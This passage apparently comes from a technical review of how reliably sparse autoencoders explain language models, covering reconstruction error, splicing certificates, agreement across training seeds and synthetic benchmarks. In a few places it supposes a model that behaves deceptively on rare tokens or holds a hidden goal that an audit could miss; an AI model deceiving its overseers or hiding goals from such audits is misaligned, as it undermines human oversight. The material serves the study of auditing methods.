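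Some changes in behaviour also leave the loss unchanged. Suppose the correct next word is "Paris", and the target model gives "Paris" a probability of 40% and "Lyon" 60%. If the spliced model gives "Paris" 40% and "banana" 60%, its loss is the same. Many researchers therefore also report the KL divergence, which measures how much the whole set of predicted probabilities has changed.

Explained variance and splicing sometimes give different rankings of SAEs. *ReSAE* (2026) describes SAEs trained only on the part of each activation that a linear prediction misses. These SAEs explained less variance than ordinary ones but preserved the model's loss better when researchers replaced several layers at once. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tested whether the separate effects of several latents on the output predicted their combined effect, using six SAEs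 at the same point in a small model, Gemma-3 1B. Across three behaviours, the correlation between unexplained variance and two measures of prediction error was between −0.11 and 0.03, so how well an SAE rebuilt the activation barely indicated whether its latents' effects added up.

Splicing is the more relevant of the two measures for an auditor, but a better splicing score does not always mean a better explanation. Chen, Engels and Tegmark left the SAE unchanged and fine-tuned the language model to work with its reconstructions. This removed 30% to 55% of the performance loss, according to IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics research. It is little help to someone auditing the original model, because the SAE now fits the fine-tuned model instead.

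Splicing also uses the exact strength of every active latent, whereas people read labels. In preliminary experiments, EleutherAI replaced the encoder with a language model that predicted the latents from their written labels, and the target model lost almost all of its performance. Someone reading the labels may therefore learn far less than a good splicing score suggests.

### What is in the error

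If the reconstruction error were random noise, an auditor could reduce it by averaging over more text. Over 1,000 passages, independent random errors average out to about 3% of their usual size. But averaging doesn't reduce an error that points the same way every time. If an SAE always drops the same information, the auditor will miss it in every passage and be falsely reassured, however many passages they check.

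Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how systematic an SAE's error is by trying to predict it from the activation. They collected about 247,000 activations, fitted a linear formula on 150,000 of them and tested it on the rest. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Depending on the SAE, the formula accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error. A similar formula for the size of the error accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in that size.

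Shrinkage alone does not explain why part of the SAE error is easy to predict. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the original activations. But if shrinkage were the only cause, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, and the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5 (1 means the same direction).

Larger SAEs made smaller errors overall, but mostly did badly on the same tokens as smaller SAEs. In the middle layers, the part of the error that the linear formula could not predict stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, provided that L0 stayed the same. Engels and colleagues suspect that this part contains fewer features that a larger dictionary could learn than the predictable part does. To check, they trained new SAEs on each part. The SAE for the unpredictable part did only slightly worse, leaving 59% of the variance unexplained,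 compared with 54% for the other, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. Both parts seemed to matter to the target model's performance, since leaving out either one raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to that part's size.

Sparsity may cause some of the loss. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves, for an idealised dictionary of perpendicular directions, that a sparse code keeps a simple cue but loses most of any variation spread evenly over many directions. A cue that occupies one direction needs only one latent. But if the variation had normally distributed strengths along 2,304 directions, the number of dimensions in Gemma 2 2B, the 64 strongest directions would hold only about 18% of it. Real dictionaries are not perpendicular, so the numbers will differ, but the bias towards simple cues probably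 remains. A keyword such as "password" is then more likely to get a latent than a state spread over many directions, such as an intention to mislead, if models have such states.

Researchers disagree about whether SAE errors are unusually harmful for their size. In 2024 Wes Gurnee found that replacing GPT-2's activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them changed the model's predictions more than a random change of equal size did. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed this on about 2 million tokens but questioned the comparison. Gurnee's random changes were equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. When Lee and Heimersheim used the difference between two other activations as the random change, it affected predictions about as much as the SAE error did, although the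 results varied considerably by layer.

This removes the mystery but is only mildly reassuring. If features are directions, the difference between two activations is a mixture of features, so changing an activation along that difference alters what the model represents. An SAE error that does equal damage may alter it too.

*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a set of preliminary results from the research programme AI Safety Camp, gives an example in which the error carries information that the target model needs. The model, Gemma 2 2B, had to choose the right verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb has to agree with "girls". The researchers ran the model with SAEs and replaced the errors at the last word with their average values in all but the final two layers. The model's preference for the correct verb fell to 13% of normal. When they restored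 about 25 latents in layers 18 and 19 to their original values, it recovered to between 75% and 85% of normal. Those latents apparently depended on information that the SAEs in earlier layers had left in the error.

The autoencoder's errors probably contained information about the sentence, because inserting the errors from a sentence with the opposite subject pushed the model towards the opposite verb. An auditor who read only the latents in the earlier layers would have missed that information. A commenter suggested that removing the error might also give later layers an input unlike any in training, which could explain part of the effect.

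### A certificate for the spliced model

A splicing score comes from a sample of text, so the true average could be worse. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* turns the score into a guarantee about all text of the same kind. Its authors, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, derive an upper limit on the target model's average loss from measurements on the spliced model, or proxy. The argument has four steps:

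1. **Limit the loss.** They mix every prediction half and half with uniform guessing over the vocabulary. No single mistake can then cost an unlimited amount, and the losses of any two models differ by at most a fixed number, Δ. For Llama-3-8B, Δ is about 17 bits.
2. **Splice in the SAE.** They keep only the 64 strongest latents for each token. On any text, the target model's loss is at most the proxy's loss plus the gap between the two.
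3. **Restrict the latents.** They run 2.24 million tokens of calibration text and put every latent that appears among the strongest 64 into a pool. A restricted proxy may use only this pool. It behaves exactly like the full proxy unless a new text calls for a latent outside the pool, and even then the losses differ by at most Δ.
4. **Allow for chance.** They estimate each quantity on fresh samples of 32 tokens and add a margin, so that the limit holds with 95% probability.

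Without the margin, the result is

R(target) ≤ R(restricted proxy) + ε + Δη

R is the average loss over all text of that kind, ε is the average gap between the target model and the full proxy, and η is the proportion of texts that need a latent outside the pool. For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, with 10,000 samples, the numbers are

6.206 + 0.915 + 0.049 + 0.748 ≈ 7.92 bits

The last term is the margin. The certificate is "non-vacuous", which means only that the limit is below 16.97 bits, the loss from uniform guessing. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also calculate a stricter limit, with a margin large enough to cover every possible pool of the same size. All three models they tested pass both versions at the layers they chose. The table gives the results in bits.

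| Model and layer | Target model's loss | Restricted proxy's loss | Limit | Stricter limit | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 10.4 | 15.6 |
| Gemma-2B, layer 12 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 7.7 | 12.4 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 30 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 17.0 |

The choice of layer matters a lot for Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers. In the next table, the lowest possible limit is the limit that would remain with unlimited samples. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test of common sense on which the original model scores 63.4% and guessing scores 25%.

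| Layer | Gap (bits) | Lowest possible limit (bits) | Same top prediction as the target model | HellaSwag score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.42 | 26.29 | 0.8% | 27.3% |
| 8 | 9.86 | 25.24 | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| 12 | 6.84 | 19.32 | 14.7% | 30.6% |
| 16 | 5.45 | 17.05 | 18.1% | 40.3% |
| 20 | 3.45 | 12.52 | 36.2% | 44.1% |
| 24 | 2.61 | 10.72 | 46.6% | 54.1% |
| 28 | 2.56 | 10.55 | 49.6% | 56.2% |
| 30 | 0.92 | 7.17 | 67.0% | 58.2% |

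Layers 4 to 16 cannot pass with any amount of test text, because their lowest possible limits are above 16.97 bits. To see why, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal followed the error through the layers after the splice. Reconstructions spliced in at early layers started with a larger error, which later layers amplified, while those spliced in at late layers started with a small error that grew little.

The poor results in early layers did not extend to GPT-2 Small, where the ordinary limit hardly changed from layer to layer. Some of the damage in Llama's early layers may come from the test and not from the SAEs. The test allowed these SAEs only 64 active latents per token, although their developers had trained them with 192. At layer 30, allowing 128 cut the number of samples needed to pass the stricter test from about 5,000 to about 1,000.

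A proxy can also pass while predicting quite differently from the target model. At layer 20 the certificate is non-vacuous, but the proxy's most likely next token matches the target model's only 36% of the time. Few people would rely on an explanation of such a proxy. The gap in bits is more informative than the pass or fail result, and it is an ordinary splicing measurement. The SAE is also not needed to bound the target model's loss, because testing the model directly gives a tighter bound, of about 5.6 bits for Llama-3-8B with 5,008 samples. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say this, and explain that they derive the bound through the SAE in order to test the SAE.

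For a safety audit, the more serious limitation is that every term is an average. Suppose a model behaves deceptively on one token in 10,000, and the SAE loses this behaviour completely, adding 10 bits to the loss on each such token. The average loss rises by 0.001 bits, which nobody would notice.

One of their own experiments shows that the proxy's average loss depends little on rare latents. At layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, they removed every latent that had appeared fewer than 50 times in the calibration text. 88.5% of the test samples then lacked at least one latent that would otherwise have been active. Other latents took the place of the missing ones, and the average loss rose only from 6.2064 to 6.2065 bits.

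The certificate did reflect this change, because η rose and raised the limit to 22.9 bits. But η counts only latents in the dictionary. If the SAE never learned a latent for a rare feature, the omission can show up only in the gap, where it is hard to see because the gap is an average.

The guarantee also covers only text like the samples, which came from English web pages. The certificates remained non-vacuous when the researchers replaced 15% of the tokens at random, but not when they used entirely random tokens. Extending the guarantee to unusual inputs would require samples of those inputs, and the most worrying ones may be hard to anticipate.

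The certificate covers predictions, not what the latents mean. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal reassigned the strengths of the active latents to other latents, using the same shuffle throughout. The gap increased substantially in all three models, so it matters which latent has which strength. They point out that this isn't evidence of meaning, since a dictionary that nobody could interpret might be just as sensitive to shuffling.

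## Would a second autoencoder give the same explanation?

An SAE that does well in a splicing test is one of many that could. Training starts from random weights, and changing the random seed (the number that determines those weights) can produce a different dictionary with almost the same reconstruction error. Someone who sees only one dictionary cannot tell how much of an explanation comes from the target model and how much from the seed.

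### When the data determine the dictionary

Mathematicians studied a version of this problem before anyone trained SAEs on language models. Suppose every activation is a sum of a few directions from an unknown dictionary. The dictionary is identifiable if no other dictionary could explain the same data equally sparsely. Two dictionaries count as the same if they differ only in the order or scale of their directions, because adjusting a direction's strength in each activation can compensate for rescaling it.

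In the simplest case, each activation uses only one direction, so all the activations lie on a few lines through the origin. An SAE that reconstructs each activation exactly with one latent must have a direction along every line. If it has only as many latents as there are lines, the lines determine all of its directions.

*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) proves that the dictionary can still be unique when each activation combines up to k directions, if two conditions hold. The first, the "spark condition", is that no two different combinations of k or fewer directions give the same activation. The three directions in the (3, 4) example violate it, because a pair and a single direction gave the same result. The second is that the data include enough activations from the various possible combinations.

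The spark condition is easy to satisfy. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that almost every dictionary satisfies it if activations have at least 2k numbers. An SAE on the small language model GPT-2 might have 64 active latents, which would require 128 numbers, and GPT-2's activations have 768. The paper also shows that small reconstruction errors cause only proportionally small errors in the dictionary, up to a limit.

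The amount of data is a bigger problem. One version of Hillar and Sommer's theorem requires k + 1 activations from every possible set of k directions. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, that is

65 × C(16384, 64) ≈ 10¹⁸²

where C(16384, 64) is the number of ways to choose 64 latents from 16,384. SAEs train on billions of activations. The theorem says that this much data is enough, not that it is necessary, so SAEs may manage with far less. But it gives no guarantee for a real SAE, whose reconstruction error is also well above zero.

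These theorems also assume that each concept is a single direction, but language models seem to represent the days of the week as a circle in a plane. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes how an SAE can capture such a shape with a group of latents whose combinations cover the plane. Many different groups can cover the same plane, just as a map's grid can be drawn at any angle, so two SAEs may learn different groups.

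### Retraining with a different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both SAEs and changed only the seed.

To compare them, Paulo and Belrose paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, choosing the pairs to maximize the average cosine similarity. They did this separately for the encoders and the decoders. A latent counted as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. 42% of the latents were shared. For two SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

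The share of latents without a counterpart fell only slowly as more seeds were added. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The overlap between seeds fell when the SAEs had more latents or more of them active, and rose with longer training.

The unshared latents were harder to label on average, but some had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865 out of 1, yet its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A researcher who had trained only the other SAE would probably not have found this latent.

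Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and measured how often each latent reappeared in the other 95. A latent counted as reappearing if the other SAE had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of runs. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because this test ignores the encoder, which makes it easier to pass, and the dictionaries were half the size of theirs.

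Removing the unstable latents from the reconstruction harmed GPT-2's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable latents, a ratio that roughly accounts for how rarely the unstable ones fire. The unstable latents' labels also tended to describe superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% of the labels for stable latents.

However, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents from different runs occupied much the same region of activation space even though their directions differed, so these latents are not just noise. They reproduced this effect with artificial data containing 80 ordinary features and 20 that shared a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, while latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about 25% of runs. This shows that a shared plane is enough to cause instability, but not that it causes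 all of the instability in GPT-2.

Longer training did not eliminate the unstable latents either. Their share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share fell sharply, although automated labels could still score well. The stable latents therefore seem to depend on what GPT-2 learned, which is some evidence that they are not artefacts of SAE training alone.

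### Why the reported agreement varies

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, argue that much higher agreement is attainable. Their measure, PW-MCC, pairs up the latents of two dictionaries and averages the similarity:

PW-MCC = (1/n) × largest possible sum of |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)| over the n pairs

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the decoder directions in each pair, and 1 means the dictionaries match perfectly. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia 160M reached about 0.80.

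This is consistent with Paulo and Belrose, because an average can be high while many latents lack a counterpart. If 60% of pairs matched perfectly and 40% had a similarity of 0.5, the PW-MCC would be 0.80, but 40% of the latents would fail the 0.7 test. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave each design its highest agreement.

The similarity measure is related to meaning. A language model rated how similar the labels of paired latents were, from 1 to 10. Pairs that scored above 0.58 on the measure, which made up 83% of the total, had an average rating of 8.3, while pairs below 0.34 had average ratings of 3.3 or less.

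Agreement was lowest for rare latents. Latents that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent. This matters for safety audits because a model that behaves deceptively may do so very rarely.

Studies disagree about which design is most consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues obtained these results on GPT-2:

| Design | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
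|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between ReLU SAEs than between TopK SAEs. Song and colleagues found the opposite, partly because their ReLU SAEs had many latents that rarely fired.

High agreement would not show which design is more accurate, because two SAEs can merge the same features. A training method that ignored the data and always returned the same dictionary would have a perfect PW-MCC.

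Two SAEs can also have similar dictionaries and still explain the same answer differently. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that for some dictionaries, two encoders can be equally accurate while activating different latents. The paper also reports measurements on Pythia 160M, using TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active at a time. The average similarity between paired directions was 0.81, but the sets of active latents overlapped by only 40% (the number in both sets divided by the number in either), or about 23 of the 40. Since an explanation of a particular answer uses only the active latents, their overlap is more relevant to its reader than the similarity of the dictionaries.

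Allowing latents to have negative strengths raised the overlap to 63%, or about 31 of 40, but made reconstruction slightly worse. Adding a more powerful encoder and a penalty on overlapping directions gave the best reconstruction but reduced the overlap to 38%. Better reconstruction therefore does not make an explanation more reproducible.

### Larger and smaller dictionaries

The number of latents is another arbitrary choice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-2 SAEs ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. They inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A latent that improved the reconstruction had supplied missing information, while one that made it worse had duplicated something already there.

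Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close match in a smaller SAE with 768 latents. One of these 657 fired on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest directions in the smaller SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. Both SAEs made larger errors than usual on tokens where this latent fired, but the increase was twice as large for the smaller SAE, which suggests that it was missing information about the phrase.

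Other latents in the larger SAEs were finer or combined versions of latents in the smaller SAEs. To study these, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

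Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and recommend choosing the size to suit the task. But the Einstein example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the further SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the remainder may include whatever is specific to Einstein. GPT-2 could also use "Einstein" as a single variable even if the Einstein direction resembles a sum of other directions.

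### What each design assumes

Retraining the same design cannot reveal errors that the design makes every time. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives what each encoder assumes about how the target model arranges its concepts. Before sparsity pressures are considered, a ReLU or JumpReLU latent can fire only on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the others. Whether a TopK latent fires depends on the other latents, which allows more flexible boundaries, but TopK assumes that every concept needs the same number of dimensions.

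Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data. They placed clusters of points, each standing for a concept, at different distances from the origin. For a cluster that no flat boundary could isolate, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had F1 scores of at most 0.5, where 1 means perfect detection. In another test, with clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions.

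They also built a new design, SpaDE, whose latents respond to the distance between an activation and a learned reference point. It scored 1 on the cluster where ReLU and JumpReLU had failed, and did best on images from ten categories. But SpaDE also makes an assumption, that distance separates concepts, and it can split a concept into overly narrow latents. The experiments are also weaker evidence about language models because they used mutually exclusive concepts, whereas a sentence usually involves many concepts at once.

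If five TopK SAEs trained from different seeds agree, that is evidence that the explanation is not an artefact of the seed, but it could still be an artefact of TopK. Agreement between TopK and SpaDE would be stronger evidence because it would also count against a TopK artefact.

### Making dictionaries more stable

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the instability during training by requiring each decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activations, which they summarised as 32,000 cluster centres. A relaxed version allows small departures. On the image model DINOv2, agreement between runs rose from 0.54 for TopK to 0.93, while explained variance barely changed (89.5% and 89.3%).

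Part of this gain could come from a shared starting point. In the published pseudocode, each direction starts at a cluster centre, so runs that use the same centres begin with the same dictionary. But the method also did better on a test with known answers, where its latents identified the objects in four-object collages with 94% accuracy, compared with 81% for TopK. Fel and colleagues tested only vision models, so it is unclear how well the method would work on language models.

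Other methods change the training in different ways. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the latents a fixed order of priority, and *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) penalises large weights.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs), removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 latents that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. The method needed only a modest number of source SAEs, but each of them still has to be trained.

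### Does disagreement make an explanation untrustworthy?

Two different explanations of the same model can both be true, just as a road map and a geological map can both describe one region accurately. So if the explanation changes when researchers retrain the SAE, that doesn't prove that one version is false, even though the target model stayed the same.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines two explanations as incompatible if they address the same behaviour at the same level of simplification but attribute different algorithms to the network, or put the same algorithm in different places. An exhaustive search found many incompatible explanations even for a tiny network that computes whether exactly one of two inputs is true. All of them passed the usual tests perfectly, so the problem is not unique to SAEs.

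By this standard, two SAEs don't conflict if one splits a latent from the other into several finer ones. If they divide a plane along different directions, we can still claim that the model represents something in that plane, but not that it uses one particular direction.

The claim "the model uses concept X" is harder to defend if X disappears on retraining and no group of latents in the new SAE can replace it. The simplest explanation may then be that X was an accident of the first run. Nelson and colleagues go further and say poor agreement between runs necessarily means poor recovery of the true concepts. That is true if recovery means finding exactly the right dictionary, but an SAE with spare latents can contain the true features and still vary between runs. In one of Song and colleagues' artificial data sets, SAEs with 160 latents for 80 true features matched those features with an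 average similarity of 0.95, but matched one another at only 0.77.

X's disappearance should therefore reduce confidence in the claim. How much depends on how often real features of that kind reappear in a second autoencoder. Its disappearance is a serious warning if the concept is common, but may mean very little if the concept occurs once in a million tokens.

### How an auditor can use several autoencoders

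An auditor who wants to show that a model uses a concept can retrain the SAE with several seeds and at least two widths, and keep only the findings that recur. The comparison should allow a group of latents in one SAE to match a single latent in another, because otherwise a concept that is harmlessly split across several latents will look like a failure to replicate. As well as comparing directions, the auditor should check whether removing each of two paired latents has the same effect on the output, as *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends. On DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11, so a matching direction is less reliable evidence in some layers than in others.

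Public SAEs may not be enough to test whether a second autoencoder would give the same explanation. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so agreement among them may partly reflect the shared seed. Training SAEs from five seeds at widths of 16,384 and 65,536 on one layer of Gemma 2 2B would mean training about 1.9 billion weights. Covering all 26 layers would bring the total to 49 billion, or 19 times as many as the model has. An auditor checking a specific claim can avoid most of this training by retraining SAEs only at the layer where the claim arose.

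The other drawback is that the auditor throws out real findings. If only 30% of latents reappear when the autoencoder is trained with a second seed, as on Llama 3 8B, the auditor discards the other 70%, including some with good labels. Rare features are the most likely to be discarded.

When the auditor wants to show that a concept is absent, this filter does exactly the wrong thing. A latent for a hidden goal that appears in one run out of five deserves investigation, so the auditor should search every latent from every run. Suppose that a real feature gets a latent in 60% of runs and that the runs are independent. The chance that all five miss it is

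0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. If the feature is rare and gets a latent in only 10% of runs, the chance is 59%, and it would take 29 runs to bring it below 5%. If the design cannot represent the feature at all, every run will miss it, and only a different kind of SAE or a method that uses no SAE could find it.

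## Can the usual tests tell a good autoencoder from a bad one?

Several autoencoders can agree and all be bad, so an auditor also needs tests that a bad one would fail. Researchers have checked the usual tests in two ways. Some build data from known features and see whether high-scoring autoencoders find them. Others run the tests on an autoencoder that should do badly, such as one with random parts or one trained on a network that has learned nothing, and see whether it scores low.

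### Data with known features

Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 features with known directions and trained four sparse autoencoder designs on them. In their realistic setting, three of the designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

An SAE can explain most of the variance and miss most of the features if a few features are much more common than the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that the second most common feature fires half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on, which is roughly how word frequencies behave. The most common 9% of 3,200 features (288 of them) then account for

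(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/288) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/3200) ≈ 0.72

or 72% of all firings. If every feature is equally strong when it fires and the directions overlap little, an SAE that learned only those 288 would explain about 72% of the variance.

The features in this experiment fire independently, whereas real ones often occur together. Korznikov and colleagues argue that adding such correlations would only make the task harder. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a larger artificial data set with correlated features. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Most of the features belong to hierarchies, so that "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is. The SAEs were deliberately given only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

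No design recovered the features perfectly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each latent as a detector for the feature it matched most closely, the best design, Matryoshka, averaged an F1 score of about 0.88. Probes, simple classifiers trained with the right answers, scored 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained information that the SAEs failed to separate.

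The Matching Pursuit SAE had the best reconstruction but was among the worst at finding features. It chooses its latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, it explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well. It seems to have used the accidental overlaps to improve its reconstruction. Anyone who chose an SAE by explained variance would have picked it over SAEs that had learned the features better.

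Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound. Every feature in it is a single direction, as SAEs assume, so a design that fails here is unlikely to work on a real model. This follows only if the artificial data are otherwise no harder than real activations. They estimate that the benchmark's features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, but nobody knows whether such a model has that many. They acknowledge that they had to guess the number of features, the correlations and the hierarchy.

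Testing against known features has not settled which design is best either. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark, Matryoshka came last. The average similarity between a true feature and the closest latent was 0.31 or 0.38 for Matryoshka and 0.64 or 0.83 for TopK, depending on the number of active latents. The other group had not tested plain TopK, but it had ranked Matryoshka above BatchTopK and JumpReLU, both of which beat Matryoshka here. The ranking apparently depends on the sparsity settings and the measure of recovery, which differed between the two groups.

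### Board games

Board games let researchers study a trained network when they already know some of what it represents. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used two small language models that had learned chess and Othello from lists of moves. The lists never show the board, but earlier studies had found that simple probes could read the position of the pieces from the models' activations. The chess model is therefore known to represent facts such as "there is a knight on f3". With 12 types of piece and 64 squares, there are 768 such facts.

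Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs on each model and scored them in two ways:

- **Coverage** takes each fact in turn, finds the latent that detects it best, and averages those F1 scores. An SAE scores 1 if it has a perfect detector for every fact.
- **Board reconstruction** first uses 1,000 games to find latents that are right at least 95% of the time when they indicate a fact. It then tries to rebuild the board in 1,000 other games from those latents alone.

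Some latents detected particular pieces on particular squares, and others detected threats or pins anywhere on the board. Many just responded to superficial properties of the text, such as certain tokens. Karvonen and colleagues admit that both scores depend on the researchers' preconceptions. If the chess model groups pieces in a way that no human player would think of, correctly finding those groups would do little to raise an SAE's scores.

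Autoencoders are harder to test on ordinary language models because nobody has a set of known features like those the chessboard provides. Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE*, say researchers must choose between toy models, whose results may not generalise, and the few tasks whose mechanism is already understood in detail. They propose finding where in a larger model the information for a particular task is present and computing reference features there. This makes the test more realistic, but the reference features come from an analysis that could itself be wrong.

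### Networks that never learned anything

A network with random weights has learned nothing about language. If SAE labels describe what a model has learned, labels for such a network should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of them. In one version, they replaced every weight with a random number from a distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model, and randomised everything else.

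A language model then labelled 100 latents from each SAE and used the labels to predict where the latents fired. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. For the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower, so the test can sometimes distinguish the two. Several reconstruction measures were similar for the trained and randomised versions.

In another control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, so nothing in the input marked two occurrences as the same word. Labels for this version scored close to chance. The scoring method can therefore detect failure, but it does not separate what the network learned from what was already in the text.

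Random networks can produce good labels because they preserve much of the structure of their input. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z lists their strengths. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the strengths z are the same, so they are still sparse. An SAE can recover them and get a latent that fires on the word "dog", and "dog" will be a correct label for it. Real layers also have nonlinear steps, but Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that a small random network with such steps could preserve or even increase the apparent sparsity. They did not establish which of these effects explains the result in language models.

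The latents did also differ in the variety of tokens they fired on. For the randomised models, they tended to fire on one token or a few at every depth, whereas for the trained model they responded to more varied tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens, which is low if a single token accounts for most of the activity. Entropy is only a rough guide to abstraction, since it was also high for the control with random embeddings, whose latents were meaningless.

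In chess models, however, Heap and colleagues found that SAEs were considerably better at extracting meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that single words in ordinary text already carry meaning and occur rarely, while a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not show up so neatly in the list of moves. A test is therefore more informative if the concept is not visible in individual tokens. A good label such as "Korean text" is little evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned, while a latent that tracks the state of a chessboard is much better evidence.

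Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average labelling score is not enough to show that SAEs capture more from trained models than from random ones. They do not claim that SAEs fail to do so.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions are random and never change, while training adjusts the encoder.
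- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder is random and never changes, while training adjusts the decoder.
- **Softly frozen decoder:** each decoder direction starts at random and may move during training, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

The table shows the results for JumpReLU SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160. Probing measures how accurately one latent, or five together, can predict a property of the text such as its sentiment, and guessing would score 0.5. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact in the model's output, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

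| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.704 | 0.843 | 0.722 |
| Softly frozen decoder | 0.789 | 0.672 | 0.735 | 0.739 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.578 | 0.694 | 0.790 | 0.551 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.609 | 0.635 | 0.747 | 0.623 |

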